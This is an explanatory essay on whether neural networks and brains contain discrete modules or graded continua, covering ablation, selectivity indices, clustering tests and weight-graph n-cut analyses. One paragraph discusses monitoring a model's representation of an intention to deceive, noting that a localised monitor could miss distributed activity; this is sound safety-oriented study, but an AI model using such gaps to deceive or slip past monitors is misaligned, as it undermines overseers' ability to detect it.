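# Separate modules or a continuum with peaks: when a neural network's internal organisation justifies talking about separate units

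## What is a module in a neural network, and what is the alternative?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely on their own. Researchers often report that an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots, has a part for faces, for grammar or for arithmetic. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the ambitious claim that large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, use largely distinct sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world.

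Such a finding allows two readings. Each set may be a module, meaning a group of neurons with strong ties to one another, weak ties to the rest, and a boundary. This reading fits the discrete model, in which neurons fall into distinct groups with few cases in between. Each set may instead be a localised peak, the place where a function is most concentrated. This reading fits the continuous model, in which function varies by degrees from neuron to neuron, possibly with peaks but without gaps.

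Part of the difficulty is that "modularity" is hard to define. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) compare it to artistic beauty, which everyone agrees is important but nobody can define precisely.

### Neurons, weights and ablation

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. In a standard network, nobody assigns jobs to individual neurons, so any division of labour among them results from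 these adjustments.

Researchers find out what a neuron contributes through ablation, in which they replace its activation and record which tasks the network then does worse on. The simplest replacement is zero, and another is the neuron's average activation. Han and colleagues mainly used a third, the neuron's activation on a nearly identical problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. The choice affects what a result means, because zeroing removes everything the neuron carried, including any constant contribution that all tasks depend on, while the swap removes only what distinguishes one problem from the other.

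### Compartments and specialists

Some networks are designed with separate parts, such as a language model with a calculator attached. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call this architectural modularity and contrast it with emergent modularity, which arises during training without being designed.

Mixture-of-experts models are a less clear case of modularity. Each layer contains several blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small routing component that saves computation by sending each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. Han and colleagues cite these models as the exception to the rule that networks have no built-in modularity, while Mahowald and colleagues list them among the ways to encourage modules to emerge. Both descriptions are fair, because the designer separates the experts but training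 determines what each one does, which may not be specialised.

In any network, structural modularity is grouping in the connections or weights, and functional modularity is grouping in what the parts do. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether structural modularity implies functional modularity.

They measured structure with a standard score, Q, which compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share one would expect if the connections ran at random. Take two equal groups with every internal connection present and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Then

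Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when everything connects to everything and 1/2 when nothing crosses the border. Each of their two groups had 25 neurons and received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit or the other, depending on whether the two were alike in being odd or even. In principle each group could recognise its own digit and pass a single bit, odd or even, across the border.

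Little specialisation appeared, even though these conditions are close to ideal for it. Béna and Goodman measured how well a separate classifier could read each digit from a group's activity, how much damage ablating a group did, and how closely a group's activity followed one digit when the other changed. Specialisation was weak on all three measures even with Q above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. By the formula, p = 0.1 gives a Q of about 0.41, which here means about 62 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, enough to entangle the two groups. We cannot infer from toy networks how often this happens in large ones, but one counterexample is enough to show that a visibly modular structure does not guarantee separate functions.

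### Three pictures of one layer

A researcher might study a layer of 1,000 neurons in a network that handles both arithmetic and grammar. She arranges the neurons in a row so that strongly connected ones are close together, and suspects that the first 200 form an arithmetic part. She ablates ten neurons at a time and records how many percentage points of arithmetic accuracy the network loses. The invented figures below show three possible results.

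| Neurons ablated | Groups with a gap | Continuum with a peak | Continuum without a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96–105 (middle of the supposed part) | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 186–195 (just inside the border) | 19 | 11 | 5 |
| 206–215 (just outside the border) | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 296–305 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 696–705 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

If the layer consists of groups separated by a gap, a neuron just inside a group's border matters about as much as one in the middle, while its neighbour just outside hardly matters. Because intermediate neurons are rare, the border stays in the same place whether the researcher requires a loss of ten points or eight to count a neuron as part of the group.

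On a continuum with a peak, neurons just on either side of the line resemble each other more than they resemble those in the middle. The standard therefore does affect which neurons count as the "arithmetic part". Lowering it from ten points to eight adds neurons 206–215, and nothing in the network makes one figure more correct than the other. The peak is real, since arithmetic depends far more on this stretch of the row than on neurons 696–705, but the researcher chooses where its edge lies.

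Without a peak, arithmetic depends a little on neurons everywhere in the row, so she has no more reason to call one stretch a module than any other. Wherever she draws a line, the neurons around it look the same.

In both of the first two columns, the first 200 neurons matter more for arithmetic than the remaining 800, which is the result papers most often report. That comparison rules out the third picture but is consistent with the first two. The same is true of experiments that rank neurons and keep only the highest-ranked ones. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent for each task in their main analysis, and either a module or a peak would produce such a set. Telling the two apart requires examining the neurons in between, with enough of them and a suitable statistical test to distinguish a sparse border from an empty one.

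Placing neurons in a row also requires deciding which ones are near each other. In a brain, near can simply mean physically close. In most artificial networks, the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves every output unchanged. The researcher must therefore decide whether "near" means strongly connected, similar in response or similar in effect, and the same layer may look divided under one definition and graded under another.

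### Graded in one respect, divided in another

Responses and effects can come apart because a neuron may react strongly to something that the rest of the network ignores. The score by which Han and colleagues rank neurons has a factor for each:

score = (activation on the original problem − activation on the altered problem) × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with that neuron's activation. A neuron that reacts vigorously to a changed sum, but whose activation has no influence on the answer, scores zero. Reactions to arithmetic could thus spread smoothly across a layer while the effects on arithmetic came from a compact group.

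Grid cells, a biological example, are neurons in the entorhinal cortex of rodents that fire whenever the animal stands at a point of a regular triangular lattice. The spacing of the lattice increases in steps from the top of the region to the bottom. Urdapilleta, Si and Treves (2017), in *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells*, simulated cells whose spacings would have covered a continuous range if the cells had been isolated. Once the cells were connected, their spacings settled into discrete groups. Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, obtained discrete groups when the distance over which neurons inhibit one another changed smoothly along the top-to-bottom axis and excitatory connections ran along the same axis. In both simulations the underlying property varied continuously but the firing was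 modular, so whether an observer found a continuum or modules would have depended on which of the two they measured. According to *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, recordings of 10 to 20 grid cells at a time could not show whether the system in real animals was one network or several, and a clear answer had to wait for recordings of almost 200 in one animal.

Whether neurons form distinct groups can also depend on the scale of the comparison. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that Posani, Fusi and colleagues found no clusters of neurons with similar responses within most regions of the mouse cortex, except in the primary sensory areas. They did find clusters when they compared regions with one another. There is a similar dispute about maps of the human visual cortex. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual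 Cortex* finds elements of both category areas and continuous feature maps.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Selectivity is how much more a neuron responds to, or matters for, one function than others. One index, which Béna and Goodman (2021) applied to whole groups of neurons, divides the difference between the scores for two functions by their sum. If ablating some neurons lowers performance by 20 points in arithmetic and 5 in grammar, their index is 15/25, or 0.6. Neurons whose ablation lowers performance by only 2 points and half a point also have an index of 0.6. The index doesn't measure how important the neurons are to either function, so a map of selectivity can show a strongly selective "arithmetic region" that arithmetic barely depends on.

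Many neurons respond to combinations of several variables, a property called mixed selectivity. Neuroscientists coined the term for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control, but artificial networks have such neurons too. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) that had to attend to colour or motion according to a cue. About 21.6 per cent of its neurons responded to both the cue and the stimuli. A further 11.3 per cent counted as mixed because they responded to both red and green, though someone comparing only colour with motion might call them pure colour neurons. The amount of mixing one finds therefore depends on which variables one tests.

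Neurons that mix features non-linearly let simple readouts draw distinctions that pure neurons and plain sums do not allow. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* compares four neurons that respond to two features. In a simple version, let a and b be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Neuron 1 responds with a, neuron 2 with b, neuron 3 with the sum a + b, and neuron 4 with the product ab, which is a non-linear mixture. Suppose that a later neuron must detect when exactly one feature is present by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. It cannot do this with the first three neurons alone. For any weights, the totals for "neither" and "both" add up to the same amount as the totals for "a only" and "b only", so the two single-feature totals cannot both lie above the threshold while the other two lie below it. Adding neuron 4 makes detection possible,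 because a + b − 2ab equals 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

Mixed selectivity does not prove that a network is a continuum, however. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues distinguish categorical from category-free mixing. If every neuron in a layer mixed arithmetic with grammar, but half did so in the proportion 70 to 30 and half in the proportion 30 to 70, the layer would still contain two groups with a gap between them. The population is category-free only if the proportions vary from neuron to neuron without clustering. Even when single neurons mix functions, the functions may still be separate at another level, because each may occupy a separate combination of activity across many neurons.

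### Fodor's modules and weaker ones

The debate over modules began with the study of minds, before today's neural networks existed. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that perception and language depend on modules, and he listed nine marks of a module. It deals with a narrow subject matter, operates automatically, works fast and produces fairly simple outputs, and its intermediate steps are hidden from the rest of the mind. It also has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The ninth mark, informational encapsulation, mattered most to Fodor, meaning that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to a person who has just measured them.

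According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor counts a system as a module if it has most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, so even the strictest well-known definition allows for degrees. He denied that general reasoning is modular, arguing that almost anything a person knows may bear on what they ought to believe next. Later writers extended modules to reasoning by loosening the definition. Peter Carruthers dropped the requirement of encapsulation in Fodor's sense, and Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module.

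Network researchers mostly use the word in this weaker sense. Béna and Goodman (2025) take four requirements from the tradition: a module performs part of a larger function, responds to specific inputs, can fail without disturbing other modules, and has limited access to outside information. Han and colleagues report modules for reasoning on the basis of separate neurons and selective damage. This does not refute Fodor, because they did not test whether one set of neurons can use what another has computed. In a standard language model it very likely can, since each layer adds its results to a common store that all later layers read.

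### What depends on the answer

Fodor cared about modules for a scientific reason: research succeeds, he wrote, where nature has "joints to carve it at", meaning fairly simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place. If a researcher studies only neurons 1–200 of the imaginary layer and a gap surrounds them, she will learn most of what there is to know about the layer's arithmetic. If those neurons are instead the top of a peak, she will miss neurons 206–215, which matter nearly as much as some she included, and her account of the mechanism may be wrong as well as incomplete.

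The difference between a module and a continuum matters more when someone wants to edit a network. Mahowald and colleagues point out that when a country elects a new president, someone updating a language model has to find the old fact among its parameters and change it, along with the facts that follow from it, while leaving many others alone. If the relevant parameters form a module, the editor can use its boundary to decide which ones to change. If their involvement falls off gradually instead, a narrow edit leaves part of the old function in place, and a wide one damages neighbouring functions.

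Anyone who wants to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour faces the same problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model's representation of an intention to deceive sits in particular parts of the system or spreads throughout it. A monitor trained on one region would suffice if the representation sits there, but could miss much of the activity if it is spread out. A peak is an intermediate case, in which the representation is strongest in one region and weaker outside it. If the peak is steep, monitoring that region may be enough. A region without a sharp border can still be a functional unit, meaning that one role describes it for a stated purpose, as long as the activity outside it is too weak to matter for that purpose.

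## How can measurements tell separate groups from a continuum with peaks?

Researchers who look for functional parts in a network often give every neuron a selectivity score for each function and keep the neurons above a cutoff. The sets for two functions can overlap very little even when the population has no separate groups, so low overlap doesn't show that each function has its own group of neurons.

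### Nearly separate sets from a single cloud

Suppose 10,000 neurons each have one score for arithmetic and one for grammar. Both scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and they are independent, so knowing a neuron's arithmetic score doesn't help predict its grammar score. Plotted by their two scores, the neurons form one round cloud, densest in the middle and thinning smoothly in every direction.

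About 2.28 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the mean. If 10,000 neurons have normally distributed scores for arithmetic and for grammar, a cutoff at that point picks out about 228 "arithmetic neurons" and 228 "grammar neurons". If the two scores are independent, the chance that a neuron passes both cutoffs is 0.0228 × 0.0228, or about 0.05 per cent, so the two sets share about 5 neurons.

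No gap in arithmetic scores separates the selected arithmetic neurons from those just below the cutoff, even though the selected neurons look like specialists. On average, the selected neurons score 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for arithmetic and exactly at the mean for grammar. But another 441 neurons, almost twice as many as the cutoff selected, score between 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above the mean for arithmetic.

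A stricter cutoff makes the sets look even more separate. If researchers keep the top 0.1 per cent for each function, as Han and colleagues did in language models, and the scores are independent, only one in a thousand neurons from one set would also be in the other. Overlap does reflect how two scores are related. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, about 41 neurons would pass both of the original cutoffs instead of 5. But on a scatter plot of the two scores, the neurons would still form a single cloud, stretched along the diagonal.

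### Peaks, valleys and gaps

Looking for a gap among the neurons in between is difficult because real groups can overlap. Suppose half the neurons belong to one group and half to another, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the combined distribution at different distances between the two means.

| Distance between means | Number of peaks | Height of the valley, relative to the peaks | Neurons nearer to the other group's mean |
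|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no valley | 16% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 87% | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | 64% | 7% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% | 2% |
| 6 | 2 | 2% | 0.1% |

Two equal groups that each follow a bell curve produce two peaks only when their means lie more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards farther out. Both curves bend the same way at the midpoint between the means, so their sum forms a valley there only if the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each mean.

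A smooth distribution with one peak is therefore weak evidence against groups, and weaker still when one group is small, as specialised sets in networks tend to be. If 100 of the 10,000 neurons form a group whose mean is three standard deviations above that of the rest, they produce no second peak, because the large group's tail falls more steeply than the small group's distribution rises.

Two peaks do not imply a gap between them either. At a distance of four standard deviations, there are still many intermediate neurons. About 600 of the 10,000 lie within half a standard deviation of the midpoint, compared with about 1,900 in a strip of the same width around each peak. We built this population from two groups, but someone who saw only the scores could also describe it as a continuum with two peaks.

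### Testing for more than one peak

The dip test measures how far a set of scores departs from the nearest distribution with a single peak. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of neurons at or below each score. This curve gets steeper up to a peak and flatter after it, so a second peak makes it steepen again. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the neurons' curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. The researcher also calculates the dip for many random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, and rejects the idea of a single peak if the neurons' dip is larger than nearly all of these.

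The test cannot detect groups that are too close together or too small to produce a second peak. It handles only one score at a time, so it misses groups that separate only when arithmetic and grammar scores are combined. Searching many combinations for the largest dip produces false positives, because some combination will show a large dip by chance. With enough neurons, even a shallow valley gives a significant result, so a significant result is not evidence of a gap between groups.

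Mixture models can find groups that overlap too much to form two peaks. The researcher sets aside, say, a fifth of the neurons and fits the rest with one bell curve, then with a sum of two, then three. Adding curves never worsens the fit to the neurons used for fitting, so she compares the models by how much probability they give to the neurons she set aside. A model that has fitted chance patterns in the first sample does worse on these.

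This method assumes that each group's scores form a bell curve. If the scores of a single population trail off slowly on one side, a narrow curve for the bulk and a wide one for the tail will fit better than one curve, even on neurons not used in the fit. Many artificial neurons also output zero when their summed input is negative, so many scores can be exactly zero and look like a separate group of inactive neurons. A better fit with two curves therefore shows only that one bell curve describes the scores poorly. To argue for groups, the researcher should also show that two curves fit better than single-peaked models that allow for skew and heavy tails.

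### Why clustering algorithms always find clusters

Many studies skip these questions and run a clustering algorithm. The best-known one, k-means, needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres among the neurons, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It puts every neuron in a cluster, whatever the data look like.

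Clusters can seem convincing even when the neurons don't form separate groups. Splitting a single bell curve at its mean reduces the average squared distance from neurons to the centre of their half by 64 per cent. Researchers often check clusters by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the neurons, but a single elongated cloud will split across its long axis nearly every time. DataScience+'s *Your clusters are stable. That doesn’t mean they are real* describes the same problem in clustering tutorials, where k-means finds tidy groups in featureless noise and the validation step always seems to pass.

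The gap statistic deals with this by comparing the reduction in distance with the reduction in data that have no groups. The researcher runs k-means with one cluster, then two, then three, and each time records W(k), the total squared distance from the neurons to their centres. She does the same for reference data spread evenly over the same range. Then

Gap(k) = average of log W(k) for the reference data − log W(k) for the neurons,

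and she stops adding clusters when one more fails to raise the gap by more than sampling error.

With a single score, splitting evenly spread data in two divides W by 4. Splitting one bell curve divides W by only 2.8, so the gap falls and the statistic correctly gives one group. Separating two equal groups that are four standard deviations apart divides W by 5.4, which is enough for the statistic to give two groups. At three standard deviations, the split divides W by just under 4, so the statistic gives one group even though the distribution has two peaks.

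A more practical check is whether cluster membership predicts anything that the original scores do not. *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters* criticises medical research that sorts patients into clusters without asking whether their disease is all-or-nothing, as the algorithms assume. It cites a comparison in which predictions made directly from patients' measurements outperformed those based on clusters. For a network, a researcher could try to predict the damage from ablating a neuron, once from its cluster alone and once from its exact score. If the neurons form distinct groups with little variation inside them, the two predictions should be about equally accurate. If they form a continuum, the exact score should predict better, because ablating a neuron near the edge of a cluster does less damage than ablating one in the middle.

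### Comparing the directions of neighbours

Neuroscientists have developed tests for populations with mixed selectivity, including PAIRS (Projection Angle Index of Response Similarity). PAIRS represents each neuron as an arrow whose direction depends on how strongly the neuron responds to each variable relative to the others. The researcher measures the angle between each arrow and its nearest neighbours, then compares the typical angle with that for random arrows drawn from a spherical Gaussian, a multidimensional normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

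For example, 100 arrows pointing in random directions on a plane are on average about 1.8 degrees from their nearest neighbour. If the arrows fall into four bundles, each 20 degrees wide, the average drops to about 0.4 degrees. A drop like this suggests that the neurons mix the variables in a few preferred proportions.

Arrows can also crowd together without forming separate groups. If arithmetic scores vary much more than grammar scores, most arrows point roughly along the arithmetic axis, and PAIRS may count this as clustering. A modified test, ePAIRS, draws its random arrows from a Gaussian stretched in the same way as the data, so they are equally crowded. But real groups at opposite ends of an axis also stretch the data, and ePAIRS then includes part of their effect in its null model. According to Kaufman and colleagues, ePAIRS is the more conservative test for claims that neurons are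 not mixed at random, and PAIRS is the more conservative test for claims that they are.

Both tests ignore the lengths of the arrows, so they cannot distinguish a group of neurons that responds strongly from a group that responds weakly in the same proportions. They also lose power as the number of variables grows, because arrows in many dimensions have few close neighbours. Kaufman and colleagues therefore recommend running a power analysis with them. Researchers can do this by simulating groups of known size and separation and counting how often the test detects them. A negative result is evidence against groups only if the test would probably have detected them.

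### Groups in the brains of rats

These tests have given different answers in different areas of the rat brain. *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland, 2014) reported no distinct categories of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in combining sensory information and making decisions. Other brain areas may be able to read the activity of such a population differently for different purposes.

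In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging rewards. In their task, rats combined sensory information with what they knew about the size of the available rewards. According to Kaufman and colleagues, ePAIRS detected clear structure, and Hirokawa's team then identified clusters and checked that they were stable. The clusters corresponded to variables such as confidence, value and reward size. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, deep in the brain, came specifically from the value cluster. This is stronger evidence for separate groups than clustering alone, because the wiring is an independent way to classify the same cells.

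However, a cluster need not be dedicated to one variable. In another study of the rat orbitofrontal cortex, Hocker and colleagues (2021) found clear clusters but could decode every task variable from every cluster. Neurons can therefore form discrete groups without each group having a single function. Kaufman and colleagues also think categorical and category-free populations are probably the two ends of a continuum, so many real populations may lie in between.

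### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

Such results are hard to compare because they come from different tasks, animals and recording methods. Researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain, for instance, can overlook quieter neurons that respond to a range of stimuli, Liam Paninski told The Transmitter. Without these intermediate cases in the data, a continuum can look like a set of specialised neurons.

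Posani, Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024) by using recordings of 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre for a drop of water. The image appeared on the left 80 per cent of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80 per cent of the time in others, so the mouse could learn which side to expect.

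The team fitted a model that predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, its outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisker movement and licking. For each neuron, they added up each variable's influence over the trial to get a profile of eight numbers. They excluded neurons whose activity the model barely helped predict, and then any region with fewer than 50 neurons remaining. Their plot of the main result shows about 20 regions, so the often-quoted figure of 43 overstates how many they tested individually for groups.

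For each region, they ran k-means on the profiles and chose the number of clusters that gave the best silhouette score. This score compares a neuron's average distance from the other members of its cluster with its average distance from the neurons in the nearest other cluster. It is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. They discarded clusters that came mostly from a single recording session, since these might reflect one mouse or electrode.

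A silhouette score alone means little, because it also depends on the shape of the cloud of data points. The team therefore generated as many artificial neurons as there were in the real region, using a single Gaussian with the same mean and the same correlations between variables. They ran k-means on these too, repeated the procedure many times and calculated how many standard deviations the real score lay above the artificial ones. Some of the clusters that seemed obvious in the primary visual cortex also appeared in the artificial data, which had no groups.

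Only three regions passed the test after correction for the number of comparisons: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Clustering weakened from sensory regions towards those involved in planning and decisions (rank correlation −0.63). The correlation was almost the same, −0.62, when the team compared the neurons' average activity in 16 combinations of conditions instead of their eight-variable profiles.

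Posani and colleagues write that even the clusters in the three regions with positive results are not well separated. The clusters also did not match simple sensory jobs. In the primary visual cortex, they depended on the type of block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, and in the auditory cortex on reward and whisker movement. Stefano Fusi, a senior author, said of specialised neurons that "they are the exceptions" in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. The clustering test supports a slightly different claim, that groups of neurons with similar profiles are rare, whether or not the neurons in them are specialists.

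The negative results also need caution. The model explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity on average, and errors in the profiles would blur the borders of any real groups. A region with barely 50 neurons is also less likely to pass the test than one with several hundred. The task matters too. The ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex was among the regions without significant clusters, although Hirokawa and colleagues found groups in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats whose task varied confidence and reward size. Neurons that form a single cloud in one task may still divide into groups along variables that the task never changed.

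### What clustering costs

The study also offers a possible reason why most regions lack groups. If neurons fall into k tight clusters, all members of a cluster do the same thing and the population behaves like k large neurons. It can then vary in at most about k independent ways. Posani and colleagues derived an upper limit for the effective number of dimensions,

PRmax = M · k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²),

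where M is the number of conditions that the population distinguishes and σ is the spread of responses within a cluster. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters (σ = 0), the limit is about 3. If the four clusters are loose, with σ = 1, it rises to about 7.8.

More dimensions allow later neurons to draw more distinctions with a simple weighted sum. In the recordings, regions with weaker clustering had more dimensions (correlation −0.75). But in nearly all regions, including those with significant clusters, a simple readout could make at least 90 per cent of the possible divisions of the conditions that the region distinguished. Loose clusters apparently reduce this flexibility only slightly, so the correlation does not show that the brain avoids clusters to stay flexible.

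### Groups that appear at a larger scale

Some clustering appeared when the researchers pooled neurons from several regions. They left out the regions that had already shown clusters and combined the rest into four larger anatomical divisions. Clustering was about 7 standard deviations above the null model in the somatomotor division and about 5 above it in the medial division (one heading in the preprint has "lateral" instead of "medial"). The prefrontal and lateral divisions still showed none. Pooling all the unclustered regions of the cortex also produced significant clustering.

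Some of this increase may come from the larger samples. With more neurons, the same degree of clustering lies more standard deviations above the null model, so these numbers measure confidence that structure exists, not how far apart the groups are. But sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because the neurons in the prefrontal and lateral divisions remained unclustered after pooling.

The simpler explanation is that regions differ from one another even when each is a single cloud. Suppose neurons in one region respond on average more to movement, and those in another more to the image. Neither region contains separate groups, but together they form two clouds. In the announcement by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Lorenzo Posani compared this to voting maps, where areas tend to vote alike but each contains a mixture of opinions when seen closer up. In a revised abstract, Posani and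 colleagues describe the structure of the neural code as scale-dependent.

The study appeared in *Nature* on 15 July 2026 as *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*. The published version covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions and reaches the same broad conclusion as the 2024 preprint. The correlations and clustering scores given here come from the preprint, and the published values may differ.

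The same effect of scale can mislead someone studying an artificial network. If typical responses differ from layer to layer, pooling neurons from the whole network can produce clusters that are just the layers. A researcher who wants to know whether arithmetic has its own group of neurons can avoid this by looking for groups within a layer, or by using a null model that gives each layer its own mean and spread. That null model suits groups based on responses, but groups based on connections need a different one, such as a network with the same weights in shuffled positions.

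## Do a network's weights, responses and effects divide it into the same groups?

Researchers can group the neurons of a network by how strongly they connect to one another, by what they respond to, or by what they change in the output. If the network consists of modules with real boundaries, all three methods should produce roughly the same groups. If it is a continuum, each method will still divide the neurons into groups, but the borders need not match.

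### Dividing a network by its weights

To group neurons by their connections, researchers treat the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a large negative weight counts as a strong link.

Much of the work on trained networks starts from Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, who score a division of the graph by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For a group of neurons X, let W(X, rest) be the total strength of the links that leave the group. Let vol(X), the group's volume, be the total strength of all links attached to its neurons, with links inside the group counted once from each end. Then

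n-cut = sum over all groups of W(X, rest) / vol(X).

A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing by the volume prevents an algorithm from getting a good score by splitting off a single neuron with weak links. All of that neuron's links would leave its group, so the group would add 1 to the score, the most any group can add.

An example network has four neurons in two pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair and a link of strength e between any two neurons from different pairs. The strengths of each neuron's links add up to 1 + 2e, so each pair has a volume of 2(1 + 2e). The links between the pairs have a total strength of 4e, so the n-cut for the two pairs is 4e/(1 + 2e).

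| Strength of links between pairs (e) | n-cut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |

The score falls smoothly as the links between the pairs weaken, and no value marks where the pairs become modules. A yes-or-no answer requires choosing a threshold.

Filan and colleagues use an approximate method, spectral clustering, because trying every possible division of a large network would take far too long. The algorithm computes the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the table of link strengths and D contains the total strength of each neuron's links. It then finds the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups the researcher wants. Each eigenvector contains one number per neuron, and a low eigenvalue means that strongly linked neurons have similar numbers. Together, the eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates, which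 place it close to the neurons it is strongly linked to. The algorithm then runs k-means on these coordinates to form the groups.

In the four-neuron example with k = 2, the first eigenvector gives all four neurons the same number. The second gives 1 to both neurons in one pair and −1 to both in the other, so k-means separates the pairs. This happens whenever e is below 1, so the algorithm returns the same two groups at e = 0.99 as at e = 0.01. Only the n-cut shows that the division at e = 0.99 is almost meaningless.

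### What training does to the n-cut

Filan and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, and divided each network into 12 groups. They compared each trained network's n-cut with the n-cuts of untrained networks and of 50 copies of the trained network with the weights shuffled within each layer. A few large weights among many small ones can create groups by chance, so the shuffled copies show how much grouping to expect from the sizes of the weights alone.

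The n-cut divided by 12 is the probability of leaving a group if you pick one of the 12 groups at random and follow one of its links, choosing stronger links more often. Untrained networks had an n-cut of about 10.3, which gives a probability of about 86 per cent. If 12 equal groups were unrelated to the connections, the probability would be 11 in 12, or 92 per cent.

The table gives average values for the digit networks and for some larger networks that classify photographs. Dropout silences randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Pruning removes the weakest weights, in this study until only 10 per cent remained.

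| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Steps leaving the group | Same, shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, untrained | 10.2–10.4 | – | about 86% | – |
| Digits, trained | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
| Digits, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% | 86% |
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| Digits, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, trained | 8.19 | 3.82 | 68% | 32% |
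| VGG on CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% | 66% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |

Each trained digit network in the table had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Pruning lowered the n-cut the most, but the shuffled copies of pruned networks also had low n-cuts, so most of the drop comes from having fewer weights. Dropout had little effect on the n-cut of unpruned networks, but it tripled the gap between pruned networks and their shuffled copies.

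Even in the digit networks with the clearest groups, 70 per cent of steps left the group. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study that used four groups, described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A network can be more modular than expected by chance and still have no nearly self-contained group.

The results for larger networks also show why statistical significance is a poor guide to separation. Filan and colleagues tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All six had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. For ResNet-50, however, the chance of leaving a group was only about half a percentage point lower than in the shuffled copies. This difference was highly significant because the shuffled copies varied so little.

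VGG networks, an older design for image recognition, gave mixed results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Only those trained with both dropout and pruning reliably had a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies. Without either, the trained networks averaged 8.19 and the shuffled copies 3.82, so training had apparently produced far less grouping than chance. This may be because a few weights were much larger than the rest. Shuffling would scatter these weights, and each would then join two neurons that had only weak links to anything else. The comparison would then reflect the sizes of the weights more than the network's organisation.

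### Do groups of weights correspond to jobs?

Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they showed networks two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, a task that favours processing each image separately before combining the results.

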